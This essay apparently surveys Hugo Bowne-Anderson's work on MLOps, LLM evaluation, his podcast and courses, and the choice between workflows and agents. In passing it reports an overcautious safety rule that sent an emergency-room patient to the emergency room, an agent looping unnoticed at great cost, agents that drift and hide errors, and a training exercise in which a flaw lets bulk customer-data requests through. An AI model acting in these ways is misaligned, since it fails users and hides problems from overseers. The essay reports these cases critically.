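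They answer that the two kinds of software have different inputs. In ordinary software, the programmer decides which inputs the program will accept and writes rules for handling them. Machine learning is used when the inputs are too messy for that, so the program's behaviour depends on data from a changing world, and its developers have to learn how it behaves by experiment.

That affects testing. A programmer testing a function that adds 10 percent tax to a price can check that $100 becomes $110, read the code, and be confident about $250 as well. A model's correct prediction for one customer doesn't make developers confident about the next, because nobody wrote the rule that links them. They have to try the model on a wide range of inputs. If its predictions depend on the time of day, the customer's history and the type of phone, a realistic test might require simulating the customers.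 It is often easier to run an A/B test of the new model against the old one on real customers.

It also changes what a release involves. Several versions of the whole application have to run side by side, and one may do worse because its data or trained model changed, not its code. Developers therefore need to save the code, data and model for each version. When an application fails, they also need to be able to bring it back to their own computers, find the fault and release a corrected version within hours or days. Tuulos and Bowne-Anderson conclude that machine learning needs a release process similar but not identical to DevOps, and that data scientists should be able to use it without managing servers.

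Ordinary software is less predictable than they suggest. An online shop with no machine learning still has to cope with misspelled addresses, surges in traffic and fraud. Its engineers can't deduce whether customers will like a new checkout page, so they too rely on A/B tests. Much of the list is therefore just good DevOps, and a sceptic could say that most teams with unreliable models need to adopt it before they buy anything new. Noah Gift, who wrote a book on MLOps, takes a similar position in SE Radio's *Noah Gift on MLOps*, where he treats basic DevOps automation as part of the foundation.

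The objection makes the difference smaller but doesn't remove it. A model trained on a restaurant's 2019 sales would have failed in spring 2020 even if its code hadn't changed and still passed every test. And if the data were lost, no one could rebuild the model from the code alone. O'Reilly's *Why Now and Challenges*, a chapter from another book on the subject, likewise lists what MLOps and DevOps have in common but says a critical difference keeps data science teams from simply adopting DevOps.

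These points apply whatever software a team uses, but they don't show that a team needs Metaflow or any other framework. A firm that retrains one model a month could keep dated copies of its data, schedule a script and plot the forecasts against actual sales. In DataTalks.Club's *Data Developer Relations*, a 2023 interview, Bowne-Anderson spoke of bringing what Netflix and Google could do to "Mom and Pop ecommerce stores". Small shops like these don't have 20,000 models to train, so the case for a full set of infrastructure is weakest for them.

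### The advocate's interest

The 2021 article disclosed that one author worked on Metaflow, referring to Tuulos. Bowne-Anderson was still presenting Coiled's work at a PyData conference ten days after the article came out. The article recommends neither Coiled nor Dask. But Bowne-Anderson joined Outerbounds within four months, and said in 2023 that he had already been working with the company before he took the job. It is unclear whether that work had begun by October 2021. The article also names several competitors to Metaflow, including Kubeflow and Databricks, and says that all of them have room for improvement.

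In the 2023 interview, Bowne-Anderson said that developer relations is close to marketing, because teaching people to use software requires some of the same methods as selling it. For example, marketers find out what people type into search engines, and developer relations staff write tutorials that answer those searches. The cynical view, he said, was that companies had invented another name for marketing because developers don't trust it. He called the teaching material around a tool its "wisdom layer" and credited much of scikit-learn's popularity to its documentation. He also acknowledged a drawback of developer relations: its projects mostly serve as teaching material, so staff do less work on their own company's business problems.

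At PyData (2022), Bowne-Anderson taught a tutorial built on Metaflow, his employer's library, but chose the tools around it so that students could swap them for others. One way to check such teaching for bias toward the employer's product is to ask whether the lessons still work with another. Students could take away the general method, although they learned it using Metaflow.

Tuulos and Bowne-Anderson had thought it seemed inevitable that the whole set of tools would mature within five years, by October 2026. In April 2026, Anaconda, where Rocklin had started Dask, bought Outerbounds. In its announcement, Anaconda (2026) quoted its chief executive, David DeSanto, as saying that companies still had to stitch together tools "that were never designed to work as one". If he was right, the prediction was too optimistic, but he had an incentive to describe the problem as unsolved because his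 company had just bought a product meant to fix it. Anaconda has promised to keep developing Metaflow as open-source software, so people who learned it from Bowne-Anderson can continue using it without becoming Anaconda customers.

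## Vanishing Gradients, teaching and consulting on LLM applications

Bowne-Anderson started the podcast Vanishing Gradients in February 2022, the month he joined Outerbounds. He released a five-minute introduction on February 16 and two long interviews before the end of the month (Bowne-Anderson, 2022). He interviewed Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai about making deep learning accessible to more people, and Rachael Tatman about chatbots and their makers' responsibilities to users. The podcast's stated aim was "more critical conversations about the challenges in our industry".

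The name "Vanishing Gradients" comes from a problem in training neural networks. A network learns by comparing its output with the right answer and passing a correction, called the gradient, backward through its layers. Each layer multiplies the correction by some factor. If that factor is a quarter at each of ten layers, less than a millionth of the correction gets through, and the earliest layers learn almost nothing.

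At first the show covered "all things data", but it gradually came to focus on LLMs. On its host page, 14 of the 16 episodes listed from September 2024 to June 2025 are tagged "llms". By March 2026, Bowne-Anderson was describing it as a podcast "for people who build with AI". It had 51 episodes in June 2025 and 83 on September 4, 2026. Most last between 58 and 87 minutes, according to the directory Play Podcasts.

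The subjects still vary a good deal. In May 2025, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation explained ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new things instead of how much it has memorised. In February 2026, Wes McKinney, who created pandas, predicted that many kinds of software would move away from Python because agents now write the code. He thought Go was probably the best replacement, although he had never written any Go himself. The same month, Alex Strick van Linschoten of ZenML, who keeps a database of LLM deployments, described a company that lost almost $50,000 when an agent got stuck in a loop and nobody noticed for a month.

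Two episodes from July 2026 feature William Horton, who works on a health assistant at Maven Clinic, a women's and family healthcare company. Bowne-Anderson recorded the first interview the day after the assistant reached outside users and the second four months later. Horton's team had put a lot of work into helping users find doctors and book appointments, but according to Bowne-Anderson's episode notes, 50 to 60 percent of early conversations were basic health questions, such as whether it is safe to eat tuna while pregnant. One safety rule led the assistant to tell a person already in an emergency room to go to the emergency room.

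Interviews like these fit the show's stated aim better than interviews with guests who have a product to sell. In February 2026, Samuel Colvin, the creator of Pydantic AI, discussed reliable agents and how to monitor them. Pydantic gave students on Bowne-Anderson's course $500 each in credit for its monitoring service. That is a reason to look elsewhere for criticism of Pydantic, though it doesn't make Colvin wrong.

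### Courses and consulting

By April 2025 Bowne-Anderson was working independently, and Catalog and Cocktails' *How to Get Out of AI Proof-of-Concept Purgatory with Hugo Bowne-Anderson* (2025) introduced him as an independent data and AI scientist. His main course was for programmers and data scientists who had built an impressive LLM demo but couldn't turn it into a dependable product. He taught it on Maven, a site for live online courses, with Stefan Krawczyk, co-founder of DAGWorks, which develops open-source tools for AI applications.

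The July 2025 course cost $1,200 and had eight two-hour sessions over four weeks, according to Maven's *Building LLM Applications for Data Scientists and Software Engineers*. In the first week, students built a program that answers questions about PDF documents. In the second, they added tests and logs and learned to evaluate its answers. The third week covered embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings, and function calling, in which a model uses another program to do something. The last week covered deployment and systems of several agents. The final cohort began in March 2026, and after it ended, Bowne-Anderson and Krawczyk invited suggestions for a successor to the course, according to *Building AI Applications for Data Scientists and Software Engineers*.

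Bowne-Anderson (2025) taught a shorter version as a tutorial at SciPy, with free materials on GitHub. In December he taught a 90-minute tutorial at PyData Global, *Building LLM-Powered Applications for Data Scientists and Software Engineers*, using the same kind of PDF program.

In 2026 Bowne-Anderson's teaching turned to agents. For July he offered a four-hour workshop, *Build AI Agents from First Principles*, at a full price of $500. Students build a customer-service agent that looks up orders, searches company documents and prepares refunds for a human to approve. One exercise contains a deliberate fault that lets through a request for customer data in bulk. Students have to find the fault in the trace, the record of what the agent did at each step, and fix the right component. For August and September he offered a longer course, *Build Production-Ready AI Agents for the Enterprise*, with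 Doug Turnbull, who previously led search at Reddit and Shopify. It concentrates on search because an agent that retrieves the wrong policy will give the wrong answer however well it reasons.

Bowne-Anderson also advises companies, but much less public detail is available about that work. According to his Maven profile, he has coached teams at Google, Instagram, OpenAI, Netflix and Yale. In his free email course, *Build Reliable LLM-Powered Apps with Evaluation-Driven Development*, he claims that teams at Netflix, Ford, TikTok, the US Air Force and other organisations have tested his method and launched dependable systems with it. He also claims there to have taught more than 100 engineers at such organisations. These lists are decent evidence of who has attended his teaching, but an engineer at Netflix can take a course without Netflix becoming a consulting client. They are weak evidence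 of what happened afterwards, because neither page names a system that one of these teams launched.

The learner counts in his biographies have also grown. His biography for PyData Global in December 2025 gives more than 3 million learners through DataCamp, and one from March 2026 gives over 6 million. Like the earlier counts, these are not defined.

### The evaluation loop

An LLM application may answer the same question differently each time, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Small changes in the user's wording can also change the answer. A few good results are therefore weak evidence that the application works reliably. *Escaping POC Purgatory* (O'Reilly, 2025), Bowne-Anderson's main essay on the problem, is about proofs of concept that impress people but aren't reliable. It proposes "evaluation-driven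 development", in which measurements guide the work from the start. Bowne-Anderson presents this as an adaptation of what machine learning teams had done for decades.

The essay follows an education startup whose application answers students' questions from course documents. The developers had been choosing between prompts by general impression. On Bowne-Anderson's advice, they limited the application to common questions about course content, dates and instructors, and tested it with staff before students. The startup is a composite of several projects, so the story illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works.

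The loop has five steps:

1. Collect real outputs. The application logs every question, the full prompt sent to the model and the answer. Before there are users, developers can write a few questions themselves and have an LLM generate more. The startup began with about 50.
2. Label them. People who know the subject mark each answer as helpful or not and give a reason.
3. Sort the failures by cause. The startup's application did well on course content and worse on dates.
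4. Change one thing, aimed at a cause that matters.
5. Run the questions again and compare.

Developers often don't apply the discipline that the fourth step requires. In the free lesson *Five Mistakes Everyone Makes When Building AI Agents*, Bowne-Anderson (2026) warns against changing the prompt, the tools and the architecture at the same time, because it is then unclear which change helped.

In an invented example, a college's LLM assistant answers 50 questions, and staff accept 38 of the answers. Of the 12 failures, seven give a wrong date, three describe the wrong course and two are too long to be useful. The developers give the model the current timetable and change nothing else. Staff then accept 45 answers to the same 50 questions.

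The acceptance rate has risen from 76 to 90 percent, but with only 50 questions, chance could have a large effect on the result. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the new version's true rate runs from about 79 to 96 percent. If two equally good versions had each answered a different set of 50 questions, their totals would differ by seven or more accepted answers about 11 percent of the time.

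Using the same questions both times allows a sharper comparison, provided the team keeps the result for each question, because different changes can produce the same total. The timetable might have fixed seven answers and spoiled none. If changes were as likely to do harm as good, all seven would go the same way only 1.6 percent of the time. But the new version would also get 45 right if it fixed all 12 failures and spoiled five good answers, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 14 percent of the time. Since answers vary between runs, it also helps to run the old version twice and see how many results flip with no change.

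The 45 is probably also too high, because the developers chose their fix after studying the same questions. They need fresh ones to find out how well it works in general, as Bowne-Anderson already advised for any data set in his slides from the DataCamp years. Fifty questions are also a weak test for rare disasters, since an assistant that gives dangerous advice 5 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of giving none in 50 answers. But the sample is fairly good evidence that dates deserve attention first, and 50 labelled answers are often enough for that decision.

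Labelling by hand after every change soon becomes tedious, so the startup also built an automatic test. It generated 100 interactions, had experts accept or reject the answers, and used the accepted ones as its reference set. Software scored new answers on their similarity to the accepted ones, on whether the application had found the right documents, and on cost, speed, length and signs of made-up information. A person reviewed answers with low similarity scores, since a good answer may use different words.

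The essay doesn't discuss a weakness of this method. Questions that the application answered badly drop out of the reference set, which leaves mostly questions it could already handle. A new version that answers the hard ones well may score no higher. Experts could write good answers to the rejected questions and put them back, but that would require the labour the method was meant to save.

Hamel Husain, a consultant and frequent guest, is more sceptical about some automatic scores. According to Bowne-Anderson's (2025) summary of a September 2025 episode, Husain called "hallucination scores" a waste of time and recommended reading outputs by hand to find the main problems first. Bowne-Anderson's essay lists detecting hallucinations, or invented claims, among its automatic checks, but it too starts with people reading answers, so the two disagree about how much to trust the scores later on.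 A year later Husain went further, arguing that a product that is hard to evaluate is probably badly designed. For example, if a data agent reports last quarter's revenue without its sources or calculations, the user can't check the figure, and more scoring won't change that.

Horton told Bowne-Anderson that for many of the clinic's tests of whether the assistant uses its tools correctly, nine passes in ten runs was good enough. An application that succeeds only 70 percent of the time would still pass a single test of that kind about 15 percent of the time. Horton's team applied a much stricter standard to questions about insurance benefits, where a wrong answer could affect a decision involving $15,000 of fertility coverage, and did not release that feature until the results justified it.

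### Workflows and agents

In a workflow, the developer fixes the order of the steps, though a model may carry out any of them. Bowne-Anderson's example is a program that transcribes a sales call, extracts the important facts for the salesperson to check, and enters them in a customer database. In an agent, the model uses the result of each step to choose the next one or stop. A coding agent might read a file, edit it, run a test, and go back to the file if the test fails.

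In 2025, Bowne-Anderson advised preferring workflows to agents. According to daily.dev's *Stop Building AI Agents*, which summarises his essay, most applications need only one of five simpler patterns. A program can pass one model's output to the next, route each request to a suitable model, run several calls in parallel, have one model divide a job among others, or have one model criticise another's work until it is good enough. Several of these patterns also appear in a guide by the AI company Anthropic that the programmer Simon Willison discusses in *Building effective agents*. Bowne-Anderson accepted agents where a person supervises them closely but advised against them for stable business systems that must behave predictably.

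An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes will complete a 20-step task correctly about 36 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time. The case for avoiding agents therefore weakens quickly as models improve, and more so when an agent can notice and correct its own errors. A workflow can also produce errors, but its developer knows where each step begins and can test it separately.

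Bowne-Anderson and Turnbull (2026) gave much the same advice in March 2026 in *Forget Agents! Let's build a workflow instead*. They taught that autonomous agents drift from their task and hide errors, while a lot of work needs predictability.

In July, Bowne-Anderson shifted his emphasis in *Stop Overengineering Your Agent Harness*, assuming that readers would build agents and urging them to keep the harness small. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the loop, the tools, the memory and the safety checks. A basic coding agent takes 131 lines of Python. He advised developers to ask how many actions the agent must coordinate and how much information it must carry from step to step, and to add components only after a real failure shows they are needed.

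His reason was what Nicolay Gerold, who works on the coding agent Amp, calls the Kirby effect, after the video game character that swallows opponents and gains their powers. Developers add a component to do something the model can't, then a better model arrives that can do it. Amp had a feature for continuing a long conversation in a new one, because the software's summaries of long conversations kept losing important details. When the summaries improved, Amp deleted the feature. Developers who keep such components may hold a newer model back.

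This is a substantial revision, although Bowne-Anderson still recommends a workflow when the steps are known in advance. The September 2026 lesson teaches students to choose between a single model call, a workflow and an agent. But the title "Stop Building AI Agents" has aged badly, and it is plainly out of date for coding, where agents now do long and difficult work and tests can catch many of their mistakes.

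Maven Clinic's assistant is harder to reconcile with his earlier advice, because it is the sort of business system in which he had advised against agents. By July 2026 it served all of the clinic's users. A lead agent passes each request to one of four specialists, which share 15 to 20 tools. Horton's team kept several important decisions outside the model's control. Ordinary code supplies the user's identity, checks for abuse run before a message reaches the agent, and any mention of self-harm sends the user to a human. An agent can evidently work in healthcare, but this one works within limits consistent with his earlier advice.

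Those limits also show where the Kirby effect stops. Bowne-Anderson relays Gerold's claim that every component of a harness makes up for something the model can't do, yet he also lists guardrails and human handoffs among the parts that will last. The second view is better, because a rule that a manager must approve large refunds reflects who is responsible for the money, and a more capable model doesn't change that. Waiting for a real failure before adding a safeguard is also a poor rule when the first failure could be ruinous. In *What do you build when the models keep changing?*, the newsletter that announced the essay, Bowne-Anderson (2026) deals with this by adding a third question: what happens if the agent is wrong? An agent that issues refunds may need little memory but still need strict permissions.

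He applies a similar test to data science. In *The Agentic Data Science Research Lab* (June 2026), written after a conversation with the statistician and software developer Thomas Wiecki, he divides work by how much of it to hand over to agents. Agents can freely do procedural jobs with a clear measure of success, such as trying many settings for a model. Work that involves recognising patterns or learning a person's preferences needs verification. People should stay involved in judging which business question to ask and whether a decision makes sense. He also prefers to take part in the first exploration of a data set, stopping at each finding to ask the next question, because a complete report from an agent gives him too much information at once.
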